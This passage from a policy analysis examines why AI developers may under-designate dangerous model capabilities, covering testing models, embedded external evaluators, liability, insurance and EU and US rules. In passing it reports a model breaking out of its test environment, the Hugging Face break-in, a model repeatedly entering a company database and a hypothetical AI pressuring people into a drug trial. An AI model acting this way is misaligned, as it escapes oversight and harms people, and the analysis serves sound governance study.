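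For Astra that chance was probably high. A working attack on a browser is hard to interpret as anything else, many employees would have known about it, and customers could have discovered the same ability soon after the release. The Hugging Face break-in had also drawn investigators and reporters to OpenAI. In biology, by contrast, a developer can interpret a slightly better result in a laboratory trial in several ways, and nobody may ever prove the developer wrong. Pressure should therefore do the most damage when results are unclear, and OpenAI's candour about hacking is weak evidence of how a company would handle an unclear result in biology.

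OpenAI may have had other reasons to rate Astra "Critical". A model that can break out of its test environment threatens its developer's own systems, so the company bears more of that harm than it would after a biological attack. The rating also signals to governments and security firms that the model is exceptionally powerful, and the company can keep selling to them through trusted access. And its leaders may simply have been worried. Each of these reasons favors the same decision, so the designation doesn't show which mattered most.

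### A model of testing that falls behind

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, offer a mathematical account of how tests come to miss a threshold. They place danger on a scale from 0 to 10. Each part of the scale has a test sensitivity, k, the rate at which tests detect danger at that level. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level of danger that any test has detected. If k is constant, the chance that a model d units past the threshold still goes undetected is

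e^(−kd).

A model one unit past the threshold has about a 14% chance of going undetected when k is 2 and a 61% chance when k is 0.5.

In one of their examples, the threshold is at 5. If sensitivity (k) is 0.5 at every level, evaluators have just under a 10% chance of never noticing that models have crossed it. If they run short of money and sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, the chance rises to about 40%. Good tests just below a threshold are therefore little help if nobody has built tests for the levels above it.

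Bova and colleagues name competition as a cause of this shortage. The first company to release a product gains a large advantage, and as the rewards for being first grow, developers spend less time and money on new tests. In their simulation, generous early funding keeps the estimates accurate until models outgrow the tests, and then the error increases suddenly just past the threshold. Meanwhile, the early accuracy can convince people that they understand the danger. Bova and colleagues list motivated reasoning as a separate barrier. Under a tight deadline, staff may dismiss an early warning as a false positive and spend their remaining effort justifying the dismissal.

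The simulation assumes the falling investment, so it doesn't show that competition has this effect in practice. A little evidence suggests the assumption is realistic. Obsolete cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. The simulation also assumes that tests never produce false positives, so it can't show whether a developer that spent more on testing would designate more harmless models.

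### Letting outsiders check the work

One remedy is to give part of the assessment to people who lose nothing from the result, which raises q, the chance that someone finds an understated danger. Outsiders used to receive a model only when it was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because problems such as the Hugging Face break-in arise much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in that conclusion because it sells such assessments, but the break-in supports it.

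In September, OpenAI's chief executive promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced its first four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models undermine their developers' control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

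Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall well short of the promise. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence behind a conclusion. It can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

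Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

The arrangement is limited in a more basic way here, because none of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI has rated a model's capabilities correctly. They are studying whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it when models don't. An assessor could do excellent work under these terms without looking at the evidence behind a decision not to designate a model.

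Anthropic's arrangement comes closer. Outside reviewers of its risk reports receive almost everything, and they may publish their disagreements and any concerns about how the company treated them. But Anthropic requires the review only once it has a "highly capable" model, a category it narrowed in July. If staff wrongly conclude that a model falls short of that level, they postpone the review that might have led them to correct the mistake. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review earlier.

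Independence is difficult too, because the company grants the access and chooses the assessor. According to a report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Karnofsky notes that many of Anthropic's employees have friends in the small world of AI safety, and that employees could become major donors to the non-profits best qualified to review the company. Having someone other than the company appoint the assessors would help, and so might the legal duties to use outside auditors that some governments are introducing. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even then, the assessment may achieve little if its findings don't influence the developer's decisions.

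### Reducing the penalty for a finding

The other remedy is to lower G, so that staff have less reason to avoid bad news. Anthropic did this in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Its risk reports now describe the level of risk, and an alarming report no longer forces the company to pause. Karnofsky expects this to make honesty easier.

However, a finding with no consequences protects nobody. Suppose a strict rule would prevent all $50 billion of the harm from a dangerous model, while a milder one would prevent only $30 billion. If staff recognise and report the danger 90% of the time under the milder rule, it prevents an expected $27 billion. The strict rule prevents more if they recognise and report the danger more than 54% of the time. The case for the milder rule therefore depends on how badly the strict one distorts their judgement, which nobody has measured.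 If Karnofsky is right that Anthropic made no unreasonable calls under the old policy, the distortion may have been too small to justify the change on these grounds alone.

Developers can sometimes make a designation less burdensome without weakening it. Fallback keeps customers who would otherwise leave, and a more precise request classifier blocks fewer harmless questions. A provisional designation, such as the one for Opus 4, is easier to accept because the company can reverse it later. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic separated the requirement from the disputed finding. Its policy called for a report on the risk of sabotage once a model reached the research threshold. The company concluded that Opus 4.6 hadn't reached it but wrote the report anyway, because it had promised one for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Staff therefore could not have avoided the report by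 placing the model below the threshold. This works well when the requirement is a document, but a company would be much less willing to pause for every new model to avoid arguing about which ones are dangerous.

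## Liability for harm from a missed capability

Liability lets people recover their losses from the developer whose model harmed them. A developer that expects to pay has a reason to be careful before anyone is hurt. In the main example, the developer bore $1 billion of the $50 billion harm from a missed capability, and it designated a model only if the chance of danger was above 44%. If courts raised its share to $20 billion, its threshold would fall to 0.8/20.8, or about 4%.

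The effect is weaker when close rivals make a needless designation more expensive.

| Developer's part of the $50 billion harm | Its threshold with no close rival | Its threshold with close rivals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | 44% | 75% |
| $20 billion | 4% | 13% |
| $40 billion | 2.0% | 7% |
| $50 billion | 1.6% | 6% |

Society's threshold is 2.0% in every case. The developer with no close rival reaches that threshold when it is liable for $40 billion rather than $50 billion, because it also bears only 80% of the cost of a needless designation. With close rivals, the developer is too lenient even if it pays for all the harm.

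### Negligence and strict liability

Someone who causes harm has to pay under negligence only if they failed to take reasonable care, but under strict liability they have to pay however careful they were. Negligence usually applies to a driver who hits a pedestrian, and strict liability to a company that blasts rock with dynamite.

A strictly liable developer weighs its expected payments against the cost of designation, which gives the thresholds in the table. Under negligence, the court compares the developer's conduct with what a reasonable developer would have done. Suppose the court sets that standard at society's 2% threshold. A developer that releases an undesignated model with a 1.8% chance of being dangerous then owes nothing, even if the model causes a disaster. If it were strictly liable for the full $50 billion, it would designate the same model. Negligence is therefore less likely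 than strict liability to cause over-designation, but only if courts estimate these probabilities accurately. No court could reliably tell a 1.8% chance from a 2.5% one, so a cautious developer would still designate some models that fall below 2%.

US courts look at reasonable practice rather than merely common practice, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), so voluntary safety standards already carry some legal weight. A developer couldn't excuse a poor test simply by showing that its rivals' tests were just as poor.

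Liability also makes testing more valuable. With a 10% chance of danger, a perfect test was worth only $0.1 billion to the original flagship developer. If that developer had to bear $20 billion of the harm and had no test, it would designate the model, at an expected cost of $0.72 billion. A perfect test would save it all of that.

Strict liability gives developers a reason to use any test that works, including one nobody has tried before. They have less reason to invent better tests under a negligence rule, because it mainly encourages them to run the tests a court would expect. A company that didn't look for a capability can still be found negligent, since a court can consider what the company should have known.

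### What keeps the developer's share low

Victims first have to show that the model caused their loss, which in US civil cases normally means that it more likely than not did. In the earlier biological example, a model was responsible for about 29% of the successful attacks. If nobody can tell which ones, every victim loses in court and the developer pays nothing. If the model had tripled the chance of success, it would be responsible for two-thirds of the successful attacks. Every victim could then win, and the developer would pay even for attacks that would have succeeded without the model.

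A victim can show that the missed capability more likely than not caused the harm only if it more than doubled the risk. Hong and colleagues estimate that the risk rose 1.4-fold, though their range extends above two. A court could instead make the developer pay 29% of each victim's loss, the share that the 1.4-fold estimate attributes to the capability, so that total payments would roughly match the harm it caused. California's Supreme Court took a similar approach in 1980, when it let people harmed by the pregnancy drug DES recover from manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share.

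Under negligence, victims also have to prove carelessness. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that many of the experts who could explain a developer's tests to a jury used to work for AI developers. Some probably still own shares in those companies, and others need developers' permission to study their models. Ramakrishnan would let juries infer carelessness from a model's clearly flawed behaviour alone. That would help victims when a model breaks into a company by itself, but it would help less when a developer misses a capability, because a model that gives a criminal an accurate answer hasn't obviously malfunctioned.

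Another obstacle is that a deliberate crime can break the legal link between one person's carelessness and someone else's injury, unless the crime was foreseeable. Developers would find it hard to call a biological attack unforeseeable, because their own policies describe one. But foreseeability alone doesn't guarantee that victims win against the developer. The criminal is plainly liable but rarely has the money to pay them.

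US negligence law covers purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly gets into a company's database and damages nothing, but forces the company to spend heavily on protecting itself. Existing tort law, under which people sue over injuries, would not compensate that company. Much of Hugging Face's spending in July looks like this kind of loss, though it might have a better claim for the machines it had to rebuild.

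The largest harms create a different difficulty, which the legal economist Steven Shavell analysed in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. A company can't pay more than it has, so it has too little reason to prevent harm beyond that amount. Suppose the $50 billion of expected harm in the flagship example comes from a 5% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. A developer that could pay at most $20 billion would expect to pay 5% of that, or $1 billion, which is the amount that gives the 44% threshold. It would need to be able to pay $400 billion to reach the 4% threshold.

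Negligence handles this problem somewhat better. Suppose safeguards cut the chance of disaster from 10% to 5%, and the developer can pay at most $20 billion. Under strict liability, the safeguards reduce its expected liability by 5% of $20 billion, or $1 billion. Under negligence, a developer with reasonable safeguards owes nothing, so the safeguards reduce its expected liability by 10% of $20 billion, or $2 billion.

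Liability can make a company more reckless after a disaster. Ramakrishnan notes that a developer facing a judgment it can't afford may gamble on a risky new model, since only a huge success would save it and a second disaster would cost it little more. A developer would also pay no damages if a catastrophe destroyed the courts or killed everyone who might have sued.

### Punitive damages for near misses

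In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's actual loss, when a model does limited harm in a way that could easily have been much worse. These damages would cover the catastrophe that the developer risked. Courts would collect some of the money before such a catastrophe, because they can't collect it afterward if the developer is bankrupt. The article responds to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), which gives tort law only a supporting role.

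In Weil's example, an AI system tricks and pressures 100 people into joining a drug trial. Each suffers $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. Divided among the 100 victims, that would give each another $20 million.

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the general formula for one victim's punitive damages:

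S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the expected harm for which nobody could ever collect damages, here $2 billion. CP is the victim's own loss, and CT is the total loss the developer could be expected to cause and pay for. EP measures how closely this kind of injury is related to the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injuries also halve the risk, and 0.2 if they reduce the risk by only 10%. EA is the average EP across all the injuries. A victim whose injury has half the average EP would therefore receive $10 million instead of $20 million.

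CT is easy to get wrong. If there was only a 10% chance that a case like the drug trial would come to light, the expected loss before the event was $1 million, and the formula gives total punitive damages of $20 billion. Weil suggests that juries could add up the harm actually done, but the total would then be $2 billion, and the developer would have expected to pay only a tenth of that. Awards therefore have to grow as near misses become rarer, until they too exceed what the company can pay.

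Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness. The award in the drug trial would also be 200 times the victims' losses, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times the loss or more would be constitutional. Weil acknowledges both problems and thinks legislatures could change the rules ahead of time.

Jurors would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate, and that a jury can at least see how the system failed. That's a fair reply, but an error in the estimate is expensive. If the jury in the drug trial had settled on 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the punitive damages would have been $200 million instead of $2 billion.

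The proposal works better for misbehaving models than for missed capabilities. If the police arrest someone who is using a model to plan a biological attack, that is a near miss in the ordinary sense, but nobody can sue because nobody has been injured. Companies might also learn to prevent the small, embarrassing failures without reducing the catastrophic risk. The discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* raises this problem and relies on the connection term, EP, to deal with it, but EP is the hardest number in the formula to measure.

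### Could developers pay, and would insurance help?

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) expected the judgment-proof problem to be the main distortion in the AI industry but found little evidence of it at the major developers. Trout considered whether a developer could survive a $20 billion bill, about the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't, and for OpenAI and Anthropic it depended on whether investors would put in more money.

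Those figures date from mid-2025, when Trout put Anthropic's revenue at about $2 billion a year. In November 2026, Fortune reported that the company's revenue had reached $17 billion in a single quarter, although it was still losing money. So the finding probably holds for more developers now. But $20 billion is small compared with the harms that capability thresholds are meant to prevent. In the $1 trillion example, a developer that could pay exactly $20 billion would pass Trout's test and still have a 44% threshold.

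Trout considers other distortions at least as important:

- Safety research costs a lot at the start, and rivals can use much of what it discovers.
- Developers are racing for a market whose leaders talk about the stakes as existential.
- A serious accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, not just that of the company responsible.
- Founders of young companies tend to be overconfident, and the boldest of them are the likeliest to go ahead.

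Trout also thinks that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not run OpenAI and xAI much differently if the companies had to keep $20 billion in cash at all times in case of an accident. This is only an intuition, but if it's right, liability would change developers' behaviour less than the table at the start of this section suggests, because the table is based on the assumption that they respond to every expected dollar.

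Insurance could correct some of these distortions. An insurer can charge more for a riskier model, inspect the developer's tests, or refuse to cover a release. Insurers also have to plan for rare disasters. European rules, for example, require them to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how insurers have encouraged local governments to adopt model codes by grading how strictly each community enforces them and setting prices accordingly.

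The premium alone might not be enough to make the developer designate the model. Suppose an insurer offers $20 billion of cover for the undesignated flagship model, which has a 10% chance of being dangerous and, if it is, a 5% chance of causing a disaster. The fair premium is $100 million. Designating the model would cost the developer an expected $720 million, so the developer would pay the premium and release the model without designating it. The insurer would have more influence if it refused to cover any model that hadn't passed a thorough independent test.

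Trout reports that existing insurance policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout proposes requiring the few largest AI developers to buy catastrophe insurance from one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research. For losses too large for insurers, Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster occurs.

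Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability can leave the people it protects worse off, even if it makes AI safer. This happens when the added safety is worth less to them than the increase in what they pay to insure against injury.

### When a warning becomes evidence

Lawyers in a negligence case try to find out what the developer knew. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week and overruled staff who wanted more time. A family would try to prove such a claim with internal messages and test results. If these show that a company knew of a serious danger and released the model anyway, the jury may also award punitive damages.

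Liability can make it risky to write a suspicion down. Suppose a developer gets a worrying early test result. If the developer ignores it and a disaster follows, the victims have a 30% chance of winning $20 billion. If the developer investigates, records a 5% chance of danger and releases the model anyway, the victims of the same disaster have a 70% chance of winning. The record adds $8 billion to the expected cost of a lawsuit. A company concerned only with limiting its legal liability might prefer not to investigate.

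Ramakrishnan considers this one of the worst features of liability for AI, because society depends on developers to discover the risks of their own models. The problem arises under both strict liability, which gives a company reason to fear evidence that its model caused the harm, and negligence, which gives it reason to fear evidence of what it knew. The damages Weil proposes could make the problem worse, since they depend on an estimate of catastrophic risk that draws on test results. But the estimate also covers what the developer should have known, so the developer gains less from staying ignorant.

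A designation is also evidence, but it can help either side. It shows that the developer took the danger seriously enough to add safeguards, which is a good defence if those safeguards were sound. If they were weak, the victims can cite the designation as proof that the developer knew about the danger. The worst record for a developer is probably one showing that it identified a real danger but decided a designation would be too expensive.

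Courts or legislatures could respond by increasing developers' liability for failing to investigate. In the example, if a failure to investigate also gave the victims a 70% chance of winning, the developer would gain nothing by not investigating. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages against companies that don't take reasonable steps to find and disclose harm, and against those that don't hire independent investigators. After certain catastrophes, directors could be personally liable if their company had skipped a precaution that a comparable developer used, so one developer's precautions would put legal pressure on the others.

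A safe harbour does the opposite by protecting developers from some of the legal consequences of looking. A 2005 US law does this for hospitals by keeping many of their reports on medical errors out of court, so that staff can discuss mistakes openly. But in the example, if the developer's record were secret, the victims' chance of winning would drop back to 30% even though the company had known of the danger. The developer would have less reason to avoid looking, but also less reason to act on what it found.

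A different kind of safe harbour protects any developer that meets an approved standard, perhaps with a certificate from a private auditor. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that auditors competing for developers' business have a conflict of interest. Weil would rather require insurance, because insurers lose their own money if they misjudge a risk. Complete protection would also return the developer to a very high threshold for any danger that the standard missed.

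A narrower safe harbour seems better. A developer that tested thoroughly, told the government promptly and acted on the result could be exempt from punitive damages but still have to compensate victims. That would reduce the legal risk of investigating honestly while leaving developers a financial reason to act on warnings. They would still have some reason not to investigate, since an honest record could help victims win ordinary compensation.

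### Why almost nobody can sue over a needless designation

A developer generally has no legal duty to offer its best model to anyone. A biologist who gets a weaker answer has suffered only a financial or professional loss, and the terms of service probably allow the developer to change the product. A business with a contract that guarantees access might have a claim, but patients whose treatment arrives later have no contract to base one on.

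Liability therefore raises a developer's cost of missing a capability and barely changes its cost of over-designation. If the developer was far too lenient, this moves it in the direction society wants. In the flagship example with no close rival, even full liability makes the developer only slightly too strict, with a threshold of 1.6% instead of society's preferred 2.0%. If punitive damages doubled the bill to $100 billion, the threshold would be 0.8%, and the developer would designate many models that society would not want designated.

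The danger is greater for a developer that was already too strict. In the earlier example with a fallback model, the developer's threshold was 9%, while society's was 33%. Making the developer pay for the full $2 billion of harm would lower its threshold to about 5%.

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for every attack but receive only part of the benefit to defenders. Some models with dangerous hacking abilities may help defenders more than attackers. A negligence rule can take that benefit into account, though Ramakrishnan concedes that legal costs and mistaken verdicts could discourage useful releases under either rule.

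Weil answers that governments should pay for such benefits directly, through grants, prizes and tax credits, instead of letting developers impose risks on other people for free. In principle this works well, because subsidizing access for vetted biologists would reduce the loss from a designation without weakening the penalty for missing a capability. But officials would have to know which benefits the designation is blocking, and those are hard to see.

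### The law in December 2026

In the United States, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. State courts haven't settled whether software is a product. If it is, plaintiffs could rely on some stricter rules. The early lawsuits mostly concern chatbots accused of encouraging suicide or delusions, so they are of little use in predicting how a court would treat a case about help with a weapon. In the first major case, Garcia v. Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the claims, and the parties settled in January 2026. California has barred defendants from arguing that they aren't liable because an AI system acted autonomously.

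Several proposals in Congress address liability for AI harms. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would create a federal right to sue developers, based on product liability. In October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. This change would directly address the main gap, because the victims of a missed capability are usually third parties.

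Other drafts could reduce liability. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a Senate draft that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same draft would override state AI laws. Negligence is mostly state law, so whether victims could still sue would depend on the draft's wording. None of these proposals had become law by early December, and any that Congress doesn't pass by early January will lapse. Democrats take control of both chambers that month and are preparing new bills on testing and liability, as EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports.

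The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence. If the technology makes the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the victim has shown that it is likely. The manufacturer's liability doesn't fall if a third party, such as a criminal, contributed to the damage.

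The directive also gives developers less reason to avoid looking for defects. A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, but the standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company knew.

Only individuals can claim under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, so a company like Hugging Face couldn't use it. Victims would also have to persuade a court that a model is defective because it gives a criminal competent help. A separate AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have helped victims, including companies, sue over a developer's carelessness by giving them access to evidence and letting courts presume causation in some cases. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025 after concluding that governments and the European Parliament were unlikely to agree, so those claims still depend on each country's law.

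## Regulation and the developer's threshold

Courts usually become involved only after someone has been harmed. Regulators can act earlier by requiring tests and safeguards before a model's release and fining developers that don't comply. Regulation can make a developer either more or less willing to designate a model as having a dangerous capability. A penalty for missing such a capability lowers the developer's decision threshold, while duties that begin only after a designation raise it.

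### Penalties for a miss and duties after a designation

In the flagship example with no close rival, a needless designation costs the developer $0.8 billion (bF) and a missed capability costs it an extra $1 billion (aM). Let x be the penalty it expects to pay if it misses a dangerous capability, and c the cost of any legal duties that follow a designation, such as audits or a waiting period. Its decision threshold becomes

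(bF + c)/(bF + aM + x).

The duties add c to the cost of a needless designation. They also add c to the cost of a correct one, which reduces the extra loss from a miss by c, so c cancels out of the denominator.

| Rule | Calculation | Developer's threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No regulation | 0.8/1.8 | 44% |
| Expected penalty of $1 billion for a miss | 0.8/2.8 | 29% |
| Duties costing $0.4 billion after any designation | 1.2/1.8 | 67% |
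| Both | 1.2/2.8 | 43% |

A government that introduced both rules would leave the developer's threshold almost where it started. If the duties cost $1 billion and a miss carried no penalty, the developer would have nothing to gain from designating any model. Penalties alone would lower the threshold to society's 2% only if the expected penalty were about $39 billion.

A government has to keep the duties, but it can limit their side effect by requiring some of the work regardless of what the developer concludes. If every large model needs an outside audit, the developer pays for one either way, so the cost no longer affects its decision.

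### What the EU, California and New York punish

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and puts extra duties on developers of those with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model has that status if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can also classify a model below that threshold on other grounds. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* explains that the extra duties include assessing and reducing risks. Leaving a model undesignated under its own policy doesn't exempt a developer from these duties.

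The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently. The Commission can also fine developers for giving it misleading information or refusing it access to a model. As in negligence law, a developer that tested properly and still missed a capability has a good defence.

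The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), which the governor signed that September, places its heaviest duties on companies that develop very large models and have at least $500 million in revenue. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. They face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if they fail to publish the required documents, report an incident or follow the framework, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code*.

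A developer can therefore miss a dangerous capability without breaking this law, as long as it followed its own procedures. If it promised three rounds of tests and ran only two, it has broken the law even if the model is harmless. That gives developers a reason to promise less. The law also binds a developer to any expensive safeguards its framework requires after a designation, which slightly raises the developer's threshold.

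Before passing the bill, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and exempted false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, according to a California State Assembly analysis. SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, was far tougher. It would have required annual independent audits, with penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train, the maximum penalties would have been $100 million and $300 million.

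New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version, which the governor signed in March 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. It uses California's size thresholds, including 10^26 training operations (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and notes that the law gives victims no right to sue.

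The New York law may have more room to expand, because it gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to write detailed rules, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. But both state laws face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

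### The White House accord

The federal government has so far relied mostly on voluntary promises. In the accord of 29 September 2026, companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, prevent their models from hacking other systems, and let independent auditors check whether the models work as intended (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Basu summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

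The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the White House announced some for the six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By 31 December each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

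These steps don't depend on a designation, so they give developers no extra reason to avoid one. The auditors could also make someone more likely to discover an understated danger, although an audit that checks whether a model behaves as intended could miss one that obediently helps a criminal.

| Instrument | What brings a developer under it | Maximum penalty | Likely effect on the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
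| EU AI Act | Training above 10^25 operations, or a Commission decision | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Lowers it, mainly for developers that would otherwise test carelessly |
| California's SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties at $500 million in revenue | $1 million per violation | Almost none |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same limits as California | $1 million, then $3 million | Almost none, unless the regulator adds stricter rules |
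| White House accord | Signing it | None | Small, and dependent on what the auditors examine |

### Could a fine outweigh a delay?

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is about $185 million a day. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million, California's maximum penalty for a violation, in about eight minutes, and New York's $3 million in about 23 minutes.

The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about 11 days of revenue for a company with steady sales. If Anthropic earned $17 billion every quarter, the maximum would be about $2 billion. But the law uses turnover from the preceding financial year, which favours a company growing this fast. Fortune reported that Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If every quarter of 2025 had been like that one, the Commission could fine the company at most $168 million in 2026, less than a day's revenue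 at the current rate. In 2027 the limit will probably be above $1 billion.

Suppose a new model would increase Anthropic's revenue by 10%. Delaying it by six weeks would cost about $780 million in sales. The actual loss would be smaller, because serving those customers also costs money, but it would still be far larger than the state penalties. EU penalties could be larger than the cost of a delay, at least from 2027.

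A developer also has to consider how likely it is to be fined. If a missed capability had a 20% chance of leading to a $2 billion fine, the expected fine would be $0.4 billion, and the flagship developer's threshold would fall from 44% to 36%. Even if the fine were certain, the threshold would fall only to 21%. The Commission must keep fines proportionate to the gravity and duration of the offence, so most would be below the maximum.

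The comparison leaves out the loss of a market, which could cost a developer more than any fine. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses. If a fifth of Anthropic's sales were in Europe, losing that market for three months would cost it $3.4 billion. This threat lowers the developer's threshold if officials withdraw models whose developers missed a danger, but raises it if they mainly withdraw models that developers have openly called dangerous.

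### Training compute as a trigger

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is a popular legal trigger because it doesn't depend on the results of the developer's tests. Developers also know the figure early. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, which reproduces the EU law's explanatory text, notes that developers allocate computing power well before training a large model. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, they must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will.

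Compute is only a rough guide to danger. A harmless model can use a lot of compute, and a smaller model can be dangerous if its developer trained it on specialised data or used better methods. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists three developments that undermine the EU's compute threshold: more efficient training, distillation (training a small model on a larger one's answers) and reinforcement learning.

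Suppose a dangerous ability takes 4 × 10^25 operations to produce today, and better methods halve that every year. In two years it will take 10^25, the EU's threshold, and after that developers will be able to produce it without reaching the threshold. Meanwhile, as computing gets cheaper, more harmless models will exceed it. The Commission can change the figure, but no single figure can prevent both false negatives and false positives.

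The harm from these errors depends on what developers must do when a model exceeds the compute limit. Suppose developers release 100 models, five of them dangerous, and 40 exceed the limit, including four of the dangerous ones. Requiring full safeguards on all 40 would restrict 36 harmless models, costing society $36 billion if each restriction costs $1 billion. Testing all 40 at $10 million each would cost only $400 million. It therefore makes sense to use compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which need expensive safeguards. Both rules would still miss the fifth dangerous model, which is below the limit.

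The drawback is that the second stage depends again on the developer's own judgement. A compute limit can force a company to look for danger without ensuring that it interprets an unclear result honestly.

The EU also lets a developer contest the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception, but the developer has to prove this, and the model keeps its status if the Commission isn't convinced. When the Commission has classified a model on its own initiative, the developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must offer new reasons. A mistaken classification could therefore last until the model is nearly obsolete.

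### A common threshold based on expected harm

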